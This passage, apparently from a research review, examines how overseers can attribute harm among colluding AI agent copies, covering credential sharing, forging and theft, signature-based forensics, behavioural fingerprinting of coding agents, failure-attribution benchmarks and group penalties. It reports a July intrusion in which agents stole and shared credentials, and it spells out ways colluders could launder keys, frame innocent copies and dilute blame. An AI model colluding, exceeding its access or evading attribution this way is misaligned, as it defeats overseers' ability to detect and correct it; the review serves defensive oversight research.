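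Much of an investigator's job is to find out where the formula's assumptions fail. If logs from the machines show that fifteen of the twenty copies were not running at the time, k falls to five. If earlier evidence makes one copy 40% likely to be guilty, naming that copy is wrong only 60% of the time. If c of the k holders took part and the overseer needs to catch only one, a random accusation is wrong with probability 1 − c/k, which is still 70% with six colluders among twenty.

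An overseer can revoke the key instead of guessing which holder misused it. Revocation stops all k holders, guilty and innocent, and is often the right response in an emergency, but it is a poor basis for deciding which copy to examine or whose owner should pay. Chan and colleagues advise against treating an ID as the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation, because people wrongly accused because their ID was stolen may lack the expertise to show what went wrong.

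### Five kinds of credential laundering

Sharing credentials is one way an action can be logged under another identity. The Hugging Face intrusion also involved stolen credentials, forged tokens, newly created accounts and agents acting at one another's request. Each method leaves different evidence outside the access log.

| What the agent does | What the access log records | Where else to look |
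|---|---|---|
| Shares a key | a genuine key with several holders | machine and network records; the message that passed the key on |
| Steals a key | the victim's key | the victim's session log, which lacks the request; records of who read the file containing the key |
| Forges a token | a valid token in any name the forger likes | the issuer's list of tokens, which lacks this one |
| Creates an account | an unfamiliar account | the record of its creation and of the credential that created it |
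| Asks another agent to act | the other agent's own key | messages between the two; the other agent's session log |

When agents collude, it is hard to tell whether a key was stolen or shared. If copy 7 leaves its key in a common folder and copy 9 reads it, the file records look the same whether copy 7 was careless or meant to help. A message arranging the handover would show that copy 7 shared the key on purpose. Without one, the overseer can show only that copy 9 read it.

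Forging a token requires the issuer's signing key or a flaw in how the server checks tokens. A forged token won't appear in the issuer's list of the tokens it produced, so the overseer can catch it by comparing that list with the tokens that servers accepted. This works only if the list is stored where the forger cannot add to it, and an agent with administrator control may well be able to add entries.

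A new account is the easiest of the five to trace, as long as only one agent held the credential used to create it. If agents shared that credential, the overseer can trace the account to the credential but not to a particular agent. Colluders can lengthen the trail by using each new account to create the next, and the overseer can follow it back only if the logs still contain every link.

Credentials can't show whether one agent acted at another's request. Copy 7 posted the figure with its own key, so the access log is correct even if copy 9 asked for the post. Chan and colleagues compare the problem to an adult buying alcohol for a minor, where checking the buyer's ID doesn't show who will drink it. Only a record of what passed between the two copies can show whether copy 9 made the request.

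### Contradictory signatures as proof

In one setting, signatures can prove colluders guilty with mathematical certainty. This result comes from research on groups of computers, called replicas, that must agree on a value, such as the next entry in a ledger, even though some of them may lie or conspire. A standard design has n = 3t + 1 replicas and guarantees agreement if at most t of them are faulty. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examines what an investigator can prove after more than t faulty replicas have broken that guarantee.

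Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, vote on whether to release the revenue figure, with t = 1. Each agent may sign one vote per round, and a decision requires three signed votes. One honest agent receives a valid decision to release, signed by A, B and C, and another receives a valid decision to withhold, signed by B, C and D. B and C signed both, which an honest agent never does, so the two decisions together prove that B and C broke the rules. Neither A nor D signed anything contradictory, so this evidence cannot prove that either of them did.

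In general, a decision needs 2t + 1 votes. Two conflicting decisions need 4t + 2 votes in total, but there are only 3t + 1 replicas, so at least t + 1 must have voted for both. Colluders can also try to reverse a decision in a later round. Every replica must report its latest commitment at the end of each round, but the colluders report an older one. Their signed votes from the earlier round contradict their signed reports, and a similar count exposes at least t + 1 of them.

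Sheng and colleagues prove that, for a signed version of the PBFT protocol, the messages received by a single honest replica are enough to do this, provided that at most 2t replicas are faulty. If more than 2t are faulty, nobody can guarantee to convict even one, even with every honest replica's messages. For 100 replicas, t is 33, so if 66 conspired, at least 34 of them would be convicted, though as many as 32 might escape. The theorem holds however the faulty replicas behave, including when they collude.

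The result no longer holds if the replicas authenticate their votes with codes made from a secret shared by sender and receiver. The receiver can trust a message if it did not make the code itself, because only the sender could have made it, but an outsider cannot tell which of the two did. Sheng and colleagues prove that no investigator can then be sure of convicting anyone, even with the messages of all the honest replicas. They construct two histories that leave the same record. The smallest case has four replicas, p, q, r and x. In one history, p and x are guilty and have forged votes from r, and in the other, r and q are guilty and have forged votes from x. Any rule that convicts p or x in the first history also convicts an innocent replica in the second.

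Sharing a signing key does similar damage. Suppose honest copies 3 and 12 share a key. If copy 3 votes to release the figure and copy 12 votes to withhold it, the record looks like one agent voting twice. The contradiction proves that both votes were signed with the same key, but it is proof against an agent only if that agent alone could use the key. In the example with 100 replicas, one thief with 34 stolen keys could in principle produce the same evidence as a 34-member conspiracy, and all 34 agents convicted could be innocent.

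The theorem also leaves out some misconduct that an overseer would want covered. For example, an agent can leak a figure without contradicting anything it has signed. The method applies only where the rules force a guilty agent to make two incompatible statements, which depends partly on details of the design. Sheng and colleagues compare three versions of another protocol, HotStuff, that are equally good at reaching agreement. If each vote includes the round number of the latest certificate known to the leader, one honest replica's messages can be enough to convict t + 1 culprits. If the votes omit this number and put nothing in its place, an investigator can convict at most one. Designers of systems in which agents approve each other's work could borrow the idea with little extra effort by having each agent sign what it had seen as well as what it decided.

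### Keys that are harder to pass on

Because so much depends on each key having only one user, it makes sense to make keys difficult to share. One method is to issue a key when an agent's sandbox (its isolated working environment) starts, make the key expire soon afterwards, and have servers accept it only from that sandbox, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. Expiry alone protects less, because agents can share keys quickly. In July, Hugging Face's production credentials were on the agents' message board within half an hour, so a key that lasted an hour and worked from anywhere would still have been worth stealing.

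Few companies come close to this. In Baron's survey, 20% replace agents' credentials continuously or after each use, 17% do so daily or weekly, and 9% rarely or never do. A third did not know. In the same survey, 43% said that setting up and maintaining a typical agent's login takes one to ten days of engineering work, and another 7% said it takes longer, which helps to explain why shared accounts are popular. Pogorelec reports that only 9% of the companies in Postman's survey have a process for retiring an agent, so a key may keep working after the instance it identifies has stopped.

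A better method is to let an agent use its key without ever being able to read it, as Steele does with the Secure Enclave. The agent submits a request and separate hardware or software signs it, so the agent has no key to post on a message board. Copy 9 can still ask copy 7 to submit a request on its behalf, but the log then correctly lists copy 7 as the requester, and copy 9 has to send a message that the overseer may have recorded. The drawback is that all the agents stop if the signing service fails. Steele runs his identity server in several regions so that it keeps working if one fails.

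Cryptographers have also tried to discourage people from lending credentials. *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (2001), by Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya, describes a scheme that ties all of a person's credentials to one master secret, which the holder must know to use any of them. Someone who lends a friend a library card in effect also lends their driving licence and every other credential they hold. In another version, lending a credential also gives away a valuable secret from outside the system, such as the key to a bank account.

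This could deter a person, who has a bank account to lose and will still be around next month, but it is much less clear that it would deter an AI agent. An instance that will stop running this afternoon has no long-term use for its credentials, and if the borrower is a copy with the same goal, the lender may not regard the loan as a loss. Some of the agents in the July intrusion gave up their own chances of finishing a task so that others could learn from the attempt. For agents like these, tying all credentials together might make matters worse, since one loan would let the borrower do everything the lender could.

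The threat might work better on the company or person who owns the agent. Chan and colleagues expect users to hesitate before lending an ID because the borrower could ruin its reputation. An owner with a reputation to protect has a reason to choose agents that don't lend their IDs and to store the keys where the agents can't share them. But the owner isn't present when one agent asks another for a key, and the agent that decides whether to share it suffers none of the consequences.

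## Recognising coding agents by how they work

When several agents act through one account, an overseer has to examine their work to tell them apart. This is common in programming, where a developer asks an agent to write a change to a program, then submits it in their own name. Even if the developer uses three different agents, the record lists the developer as the only author.

Researchers have tried to identify coding agents by their habits, using methods related to stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style to work out who wrote an anonymous text.

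### Pull requests on GitHub

Programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub propose changes through pull requests, each with a title, a description and one or more commits, which are saved steps with a short message each. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) studied 33,580 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Ghaleb measured 41 features of each pull request, such as the length of the description, the share of commit messages with several lines, and the number of conditional statements in the new code. Using these features, a classifier, which is a program that learns from labelled examples, identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%.

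F1 combines two rates. Precision is the share of the pull requests attributed to an agent that really came from it. Recall is the share of an agent's pull requests that the classifier attributed to it. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For Claude Code, precision was 82% but recall only 57%, which gives an F1 of 67%. The headline figure is much higher because it weights each agent by its number of pull requests, and Codex wrote 65% of them. If all five agents count equally, the average is about 89%.

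To test the classifier, Ghaleb divided the pull requests into five parts with the same mix of agents, trained it on four parts and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each part. Pull requests from the same project could be in both the training and test parts, so the classifier may have learned the project's conventions as well as the agent's.

The share of commit messages with more than one line mattered most, accounting for 44.7% of the total feature importance. Ghaleb took this to mean that Codex writes unusually detailed commit messages. The next most important feature, at 10.1%, was how concentrated a change was in a few files. Features of the code itself ranked lower.

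In August, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) reversed that reading. Codex writes the shortest commit messages of the five agents, with a median of 35 characters. An importance score shows that a feature helps to identify an agent, but not whether the agent scores high or low on it. Some of the other agents also add lines that name the tool, and these make a one-line message look longer. On average, 84% of the commit messages in a Devin pull request had several lines when these additions were counted, and 28% when they were removed. So part of what looked like style came from lines that anyone can delete or forge.

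After removing the signatures, links to the tools and mentions of their names, Ghaleb still got a weighted F1 of 94.7% from descriptions and commit messages alone. On projects the classifier had not seen in training, the weighted F1 fell to 90.0%, and the F1 with the five agents counted equally was 73.8%.

Claude Code was the exception, with an F1 of only 44.6% once its signature was removed. It is the only one of the five agents that commits under the developer's own account, and the dataset's compilers could recognise its work only by the signature. The classifier therefore did worst on the agent that most resembles a hidden one, although it also had only 458 examples of Claude Code to learn from.

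It is easier to tell that some agent was involved than to tell which one. Ghaleb examined 6,618 pull requests that the dataset labels as human and found that 5% openly credited an AI tool. A classifier that was not given these credits rated 87 of the pull requests as more than 90% likely to be an agent's work, and 39% of those 87 contained such a credit. The rest may be undisclosed agent work or false alarms, and nobody can check which.

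The classifier identified agents much less reliably from their code than from their descriptions and commit messages, which is the most awkward finding for someone overseeing colluding agents. On a sample with more equal numbers from each agent, it scored 58.9% from the code and 89.0% from the descriptions and commit messages. If one agent wrote a piece of sabotage and another wrote the description, the classifier would probably name the second, though Ghaleb did not test such mixtures.

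### Sequences of steps

An overseer may also have a record of an agent's steps without knowing which agent took them. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) identifies agents from such sequences of steps. Each of the ten agents studied combines a model with a harness, which is the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools.

The method first builds a vocabulary of recurring steps, starting from basic actions such as searching the project, reading a file, editing and running a test. A program finds the pair of neighbouring actions that occurs most often across all the runs and replaces it everywhere with a single new entry. If "edit, then test" is the most common pair, it becomes one step, and a later round may join it to the edit that often follows. This is byte-pair encoding, which developers of language models use to divide text into chunks. Oderinwale stopped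 at 192 entries, the vocabulary size that best grouped runs by agent.

A classifier trained on these patterns identified the agent behind an unseen run 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for random guessing. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on tasks absent from its training data, so the classifier was not simply matching agents to tasks. Some habits are easy to see. For example, 60% of Claude 4's transitions went straight from reading one file to reading another, five times the baseline rate.

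Scores for individual agents varied widely around this average, however. One of the ten, Agentless, follows a nearly fixed script of 13 steps, so it is easy to recognise. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both old models that ran in the same harness, were the hardest to tell apart, with F1 scores of 20–30%.

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with 24 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers gave each model three small programming tasks, each in two versions. In one task, for example, the first test run either works normally or fails with a temporary error, and the researchers record whether the agent retries at once or looks for the cause. From six runs, their program identified the right model 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the harness. The program needs separate reference samples for every harness, and it wrongly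 attributed 12% to 15% of samples from models outside its list to models on the list.

These tests can show which model is behind an agent that is still running, so they can show which agent leaked a file last week only if the suspects run on different models. In the July intrusion, about 95% of the agents ran on the same model.

### Two copies of one model

In the company with the leaked revenue figure, all twenty suspects are copies of one model. If two copies also have the same instructions, tools and history, they have the same probability of taking any given next step. A sequence of steps therefore gives no evidence about which of the two took it, just as a shared key doesn't. Two runs will still differ, because models choose their words partly at random, but the differences aren't characteristic of either copy and won't recur in its next piece of work.

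Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, come closest to measuring whether coding agents can be recognised by how they work. They took 60 pairs of agents from a collection of 143,209 runs. The agents in each pair used the same harness but different models, and solved almost the same share of tasks. The paper compares each pair on six measures, such as the number of actions and the number of tests run. In 96.7% of the pairs, the two agents differed clearly on at least three of these measures.

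They then compared two random halves of a single agent's runs. The halves differed on three or more measures only 0.78% of the time. On the number of actions alone, they appeared to differ in 6.3% of comparisons, close to the 5% expected by chance. Every run is a separate instance, so this amounts to comparing two groups of identical copies and finding nothing to distinguish them. The comparison was a check on random noise, not an attempt to identify instances, and no instance worked on several tasks, which might have let it develop habits of its own.

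Copies that differ in some way are another matter. Developers can set how much effort a model puts into reasoning. At the lowest setting, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed its changes after the last edit in 12.7% of runs, and at the highest setting tested it did so in 66.8%. Suppose copy 4 runs at the low setting and copy 7 at the high one, and the overseer at first thinks them equally likely to have made a harmful change. If the log of their shared account shows a review after the last edit, then

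probability that copy 7 did it = 66.8 / (66.8 + 12.7) = 84%

That is useful evidence if neither copy is trying to mislead anyone. But copy 4 can produce the same evidence against copy 7 by running one extra command.

An agent's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model, also leaves traces in its conversations. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, trained a program to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent. In their main test, the agents in each pair ran on the same model, so the program had to judge only whether they had the same system prompt. It had not seen any of these prompts in training. It rated a random matching pair above a random non-matching pair 77% of the time, and 94% of the time when it could combine 50 conversations from each agent. An overseer with one leaked document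 is closer to the 77% case.

This would help if the twenty copies had different jobs, such as clearing figures and posting them. It would not distinguish two copies with the same job, because White and colleagues define an agent by its model and prompt, so two such copies count as one agent.

Copies of the same agent may start to behave differently as they work. Many agents save notes and instructions for themselves, and Leshin, Shah and Timmis point out in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* that edits to these files directly steer what an agent does later. A copy that has worked on tax returns for a month may well write differently from one that has worked on payroll. Nobody seems to have measured how soon such differences become large enough to identify a copy.

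In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) compared posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with posts on Reddit, and found the individual agents easier to tell apart than the human users. They attribute this to a few accounts with unusual styles that posted in enormous volume. They did not know which models or prompts the accounts used, so the differences may come from those rather than from styles particular to individual agents.

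No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have told apart instances that share weights, tools and instructions. If the instances also have identical histories, no study of style can tell them apart.

### Imitation and disguise

Colluding agents that run on different models could try to hide their habits or copy another agent's. The studies have tested mild disguises. Wang and colleagues instructed six models to conceal or misstate their identity, which lowered identification accuracy from 97.2% to 91.7% in one harness but not in another. White and colleagues had a second model rephrase everything an agent wrote. This made single pairs of conversations harder to match, but when the program combined ten pairs, it still rated a random matching case above a random non-matching one 94% of the time.

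None of these tests included an agent that tried to imitate how another particular agent works. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their study and cite earlier work in which a provider could tune a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. Ghaleb expects that adding a few lines to a project's instruction file telling the agent to write plainly would make its work harder to recognise.

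Models can also come to resemble each other without any intention to deceive. One of Oderinwale's ten agents had learned from recorded runs of another, Claude 3.7. On a scale from 0 (identical habits) to 1 (nothing in common), the two were 0.25 apart, partly because they shared a harness. A single model's habits in two different harnesses were 0.53 apart. An overseer relying on habits alone could therefore more easily mistake the student for its teacher than recognise the same model in two harnesses.

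The same problem affects prose. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini models have distinct writing styles, but that the newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models write like Claude or GPT. The closer a model's style was to one company's, the more often AI detectors attributed its texts to that company. This resemblance would affect an investigation in much the same way as deliberate framing, although it was not an attempt to frame anyone.

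Style may even help colluders find one another. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) challenges the idea that removing names from prompts stops agents from recognising which models they are working with. A trained classifier identified the model behind short political statements with an F1 of 97.8%, although the test had only 24 statements. It is less clear whether an agent would notice the same cues during its ordinary work.

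One copy of a model can frame another without any skill in imitation. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that private instructions could reproduce any given post, so no one can tell from a single post whether a human directed the agent that wrote it. A similar argument applies when one copy poses as another. If copy 7 obtains copy 4's instructions and notes and works from them, it will behave as copy 4 would, so an overseer will have no mistakes in the imitation to detect.

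Wording each copy's instructions differently could help an overseer tell the copies apart, but only weakly if the meaning stays the same. When White and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a prompt from a version with the same meaning, accuracy fell below 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Each classifier also needed roughly a thousand labelled conversations per prompt, far more than most copies will produce before they stop running.

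## Finding the responsible agent in a complete log

Suppose the log records every message and action under the name of the right instance, as the transcripts from the July intrusion came close to doing. The overseer can then look up who took any step, but still has to work out which steps caused the harm, and the log may contain a hundred steps by several agents who all made mistakes.

Researchers call this problem failure attribution. Most of them study it to help developers fix teams of agents that make mistakes, so their results apply more to accidental errors than to collusion.

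### Who&When and the decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the standard test, a dataset called Who&When, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They gave teams of agents questions that required work such as searching the web and reading files, and kept the logs of the runs that failed. The dataset contains 184 failures from 127 teams. A program assembled 126 of the teams, each for a particular question. The remaining team, Magentic-One, has five specialised agents designed by hand and accounts for 58 of the failures.

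Three experts read the logs and marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure, which took them 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements and settled these by discussion.

The experts were looking for the decisive error, meaning a mistake whose correction would have saved the task. Write τ for the original run and τ(i,t) for the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The error is decisive if

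Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A team had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The decisive error came at step 16, because a correct comparison there would have given six.

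The experts applied this definition by reading each log and judging what would have happened if the mistake had been corrected. They did not rerun the tasks.

### How well language models find it

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking a language model to find the decisive error. They gave it the whole log at once, showed it the log one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or asked which half contained the mistake and repeated the question on that half until one step was left.

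Reading the whole log was best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy on average, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Reading one step at a time was best for naming the decisive step, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps. Most of these tests used GPT-4o, but the reasoning models of the time did little better.

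Methods have improved a lot since then. DeFA, from October 2026, uses a language model to link each step in the log to later steps that used its output. It then picks out suspicious steps and follows the links backwards to find where each error came from, and forwards to see whether later steps repeated or corrected it. Finally, the model compares the candidate steps, judging whether the agent could have acted correctly at each one and whether this would have saved the task. On Who&When, DeFA named the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 52.7% of the time. The same model reading the whole log in one go scored 62.5% and 17.9%.

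Better models also help. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 could name the decisive step in 46.4% of the logs from automatically assembled teams just by reading them, compared with 13.5% for GPT-4o in the original tests. Letting Claude Opus 5 build and explore a map of each log raised its success rate to 55.2%.

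These logs have at most ten steps, however. On the much longer logs from Magentic-One, the most realistic team in the dataset, the same method found the step where the failure began only 29.3% of the time. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the year's best methods, which did slightly better at 33.3%. It runs each log through a language model, records the model's internal activations at every step, and uses a small network trained on about 2,500 other runs to recognise the steps where failures began.

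Scores are higher on a successor, Who&When Pro, whose makers planted errors in the runs. On the subset Deng and colleagues used, DeFA named the right agent in 85.4% of the multi-agent logs and the right step in 80.3% of all logs. Jin and colleagues' program found the right step 91.4% of the time after training on other runs from the same benchmark. Planted errors seem easier to find than natural ones, and training on them may partly teach a program what planted errors look like.

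Part of the difficulty is telling an agent that makes an error from one that passes it on. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly reported that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. An agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. The paper's method checks selected handoffs to see whether the receiving agent faithfully used what it was given. Adding the results of these checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. The method would probably be harder to apply to colluders, because one could deliberately supply a false figure and another could claim to have trusted it.

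Fuller records do not solve the problem either. The benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) includes the inputs to each step, which Who&When leaves out. Su, Zhang and colleagues tested systems on these logs in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (2026). The best system named the right agent in 71% of the logs, but no system found the right step more than 39% of the time. These results suggest that Reid and colleagues are too optimistic when they treat finding the decisive step in a complete record as a problem that better record-keeping can solve.

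### Failures without a single culprit

Sometimes there is no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied single agents serving simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They replayed 596 failed runs, looking for an action after which the agent could no longer reach the right outcome, and found one in only 66. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded.

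This also affects how informative the accuracy figures are. If annotators mark the point where an agent gave up, the marked step is usually at the end of the log. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that always chose the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. On the failures where replay confirmed a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

Experts can also reasonably disagree about who was responsible, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that accepts several expert answers for the same failure. Du and Chen (2026) report in *Audita* that in 58.7% of the Who&When logs, an agent whose job was to check or direct the others stayed silent through the decisive error, and the annotators blamed a different agent. This is one likely source of disagreement, because whether the silent agent was also responsible depends on what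 its job required.

### Agents that hide or shift blame

None of the agents in Who&When was trying to cause a failure or to make another agent look responsible, so an overseer can't assume that the same accuracy would hold for agents that were.

In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) tested agents that disguise what they do. They put one malicious agent in a team of four, where each agent did part of a task and delegated the rest to another. In some attacks, the malicious agent gave an honest one a false result to build on, or instructed it to return a wrong answer. In others, it persuaded an honest agent to reveal its stored memories. Each agent signed its messages and included a code derived from the previous message, so the log showed who had sent each message and in what order.

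A language model then read the log and named a culprit. With instructions adapted from Who&When, it was right 64% of the time on average across seven kinds of attack. With instructions that described a malicious agent and its possible aims, it was right 96% of the time. Accuracy rose most for the theft of one agent's memories, from 14% to 100%. This makes sense because the team often still answered the question correctly, so a judge looking for the cause of a failure had little to find. With the second set of instructions, false intermediate results were the hardest to trace, at 83%.

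This is encouraging, but the test made the judge's task easier. Laws and colleagues assumed that malicious agents did not collude, and they told the judge that there was at most one. They also told it that an attack had taken place, so the results do not show how often it would accuse someone after an accidental failure. This is a concern because, in Du and Chen's simulated accidents where nobody was at fault, an older language model blamed somebody every time, even though its instructions allowed it to answer "NONE".

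### Two leaks and three harmless parts

Colluding agents can arrange their actions so that the decisive-error test gives the wrong answer even when the judge makes no mistakes.

Suppose that copies 7 and 9 in the company with twenty copies each post the unpublished revenue figure on the public forum. Correcting either action alone would not keep the figure private, because the other copy's post would still reveal it. Neither action is therefore decisive, so nobody is responsible. However, Zhang and colleagues' definition lets later actions change after a correction "to ensure correctness". If the second post can change in this way, the copy that posted first is wholly responsible and the other is not responsible at all. Neither result makes sense when both copies deliberately leaked the figure.

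Suppose three copies build a program that steals the company's accounts. Copy 2 writes a routine that reads the accounts, copy 9 writes one that encrypts files, and copy 15 writes one that sends files to an outside address. Each routine is harmless on its own and has ordinary uses. If any of the three had refused, the theft would not have happened, so all three actions are decisive. Under the rule that the earliest error counts, the copy that finished first gets all the blame.

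Two measures from outside AI research spread responsibility more sensibly. The first, the Shapley value, comes from cooperative game theory. Let v(S) be 1 if the agents in group S would cause the harm by themselves, and 0 otherwise. If the agents join the group one at a time, each gets credit for the change in v when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

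In the case of the two leaks, the copies can join in two orders. The first to join causes the harm and gets a credit of 1, and the second gets 0, so each copy averages 1/2. In the case of the stolen accounts, the three copies can join in six orders, and only the last to join completes the program and gets a credit of 1. Each copy comes last in two of the six orders, so each averages 1/3.

The other measure is the degree of responsibility, which Du and Chen take from the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. Count the smallest number of other agents' actions, k, that would have to change before the outcome depended on this agent alone. Then

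degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Copy 7's leak would have mattered if copy 9 had not leaked, so k = 1 and copy 7's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The theft already depends on each copy, so k = 0 and each has a degree of 1.

| | Two copies leak the same figure | Three copies each write a part |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive errors | none | all three |
| Shapley value of each copy | 1/2 | 1/3 |
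| Degree of responsibility of each copy | 1/2 | 1 |
| Total of the degrees | 1 | 3 |

The Shapley values always add up to 1 when the whole group causes the harm, so they are convenient for dividing a bill. The degrees have no fixed total. They measure how close each agent was to being able to prevent the harm, and they can differ between cases where the Shapley values are the same. If three copies had leaked the figure, each would have a Shapley value of 1/3, as in the theft, but a degree of 1/3 instead of 1.

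### What the numbers leave open

Both measures can assign responsibility to several colluders at once, and they give zero to a copy whose presence could never have made a difference. But they do not show who meant to cause harm. If copy 9 had written its encryption routine for backups, without knowing about the theft, its numbers would be the same.

The shares also depend on what would have happened in situations the log doesn't contain. Suppose copy 12 had a spare encryption routine ready and would have supplied it if copy 9 had refused. Copy 9 now completes the program in only 2 of the 24 orders, those in which copies 2 and 15 join before it and copy 12 joins after it. Its Shapley value falls from 1/3 to 1/12. Copy 12, which did nothing, also gets 1/12, while copies 2 and 15 get 5/12 each. An overseer who didn't know about the spare routine would calculate different shares from the same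 log.

If penalties are proportional to each agent's share, colluders could reduce their individual penalties by involving more copies. When ten copies leak the same figure, each has a share of 1/10 on either measure.

Colluding agents could also frame an innocent one. Du and Chen describe an attack in which a malicious agent does harm only if a particular message from its victim is present. For example, copy 9 might leak the figure only on days when copy 4 has filed its usual summary. Without that summary there would be no leak, so both copies have a Shapley value of 1/2 and a degree of 1, even though nothing in the log is forged.

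Du and Chen address this by asking separately whether an agent's conduct made a difference and whether it broke a rule that applied to that agent. Their system finds an agent culpable only if both are true, so it would clear copy 4. In 600 simulated incidents, attacks of this kind always made the victim a full cause of the harm, but the system never found the victim culpable and always identified the attacker. Their guarantees assume that nobody steals signing keys, that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel, and that the overseer can rerun the system exactly. Colluders would have good reason to steal keys and to influence one another outside the channel, and the overseer may not be able to rerun models hosted by another company exactly.

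This approach protects innocent agents well, but it can clear guilty ones. If no rule forbids writing an encryption routine, all three copies in the theft followed the rules. The overseer could add a rule against secret arrangements, but would then have to prove that the copies had made one.

### Penalising the whole group

When the overseer can't separate the agents' shares of responsibility, one option is to penalise everyone. The economist Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studies a similar problem, in which an employer can see what a team produces but not how hard each member works. If the members divide the proceeds among themselves, each receives only part of what its own effort adds, so they all do too little. Holmström showed that no way of dividing the whole proceeds solves this problem, but a penalty on every member when the team falls short can, provided somebody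 outside the team keeps the forfeited money.

An overseer that penalizes every copy doesn't have to work out who did what. The penalty also gives members a reason to restrain one another. Suppose each colluder expects to gain 10 from the theft, and the overseer will impose a penalty of 50 on every copy if the accounts are stolen. A copy that refuses to write its routine gives up 10 but avoids losing 50, so it is better off refusing.

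The same penalty may not prevent the two leaks. If copy 7 expects copy 9 to leak the figure anyway, it loses 10 by holding back and is still penalized, however large the penalty is. Both copies would be better off if neither leaked, but each has to trust the other to hold back. Group penalties therefore work best when the collusion needs every member, and colluders can weaken them by having a replacement ready.

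Penalties on the whole group also punish innocent agents. If two of the twenty copies leaked the figure, the other 18 are penalised despite doing nothing wrong. OpenAI stopped all use of its research model in July as a precaution rather than a punishment, but this had the same effect on agents that had refused to join the attack. A hostile agent could also cause harm on purpose so that the overseer would shut down the rest.

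Laws and colleagues narrow the blame to a smaller group, a pair of agents. If one agent reports that a message from another has an invalid signature, the overseer can't tell whether the sender or the receiver is lying, so their system blames both. They prove that at least one of them must be malicious. In their tests, the pairs always included the culprit, so half of the accused were innocent. They suggest recording the suspect pairs over time, since a malicious agent would appear in many of them while honest agents would mostly have clean records.

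Colluders could use this record to frame an honest agent. If three colluders each falsely reject one message from copy 4, copy 4 appears in three suspect pairs and each colluder appears in only one. The proof still holds because every pair contains a malicious agent, but the agent that appears in the most pairs is innocent.

As with lending credentials, the threat of a penalty may have little effect on an instance that is about to stop running, and more on the company that runs it.

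### Rewarding the first to report

Competition authorities face the same problem with cartels, whose members agree on prices in secret. Many authorities don't punish the first member to report the others, so each member has to worry that another will report first.

Suppose again that a colluder gains 10 from a plan and faces a penalty of 50 if caught. If the overseer would catch it only 10% of the time without an informer, the expected penalty is 5 and the plan is worthwhile. But if there is an even chance that a partner will report it, the expected penalty rises to 27.5. The colluder then does better to report first, even though it gives up the 10.

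Leniency does not depend on who could have prevented the harm, so it can work against the two leaks as well as the theft. An informer may also know things the log does not make clear, such as which ordinary-looking message was a signal, or where the group kept its notes. The overseer needs proof of an arrangement to convict the three programmers, and this information could supply it.

The main danger is false reports against innocent agents. The leader of a plan could also report its followers and go free. The overseer should therefore reward only information it can check independently. Evidence that the accused agent made a difference is not enough, because copy 9 could create that evidence against copy 4. The overseer would need to confirm something the accused agent itself did, such as agreeing to the plan in a signed message.

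In *POIROT* (2026), the agents audit themselves after a failure and can name several components as its origin. Being able to name several would be useful against a colluding group, but colluders could use their role as auditors to protect one another.

There is little evidence of how language-model agents would respond to either scheme, and neither seems to have been tested directly on colluding agents. The July intrusion doesn't show how they would respond, because nobody had offered those agents a reward for reporting. Copies of one model tend to reason alike, so they may respond differently from the members of a cartel. If the model is inclined to accept the offer, each copy runs a real risk that another will report first. If it isn't, that risk is small and the offer may achieve nothing. An overseer could test the model's response beforehand by staging a conspiracy among test copies and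 offering leniency to the first one that reports it.

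## Fingerprinting codes for finding who leaked

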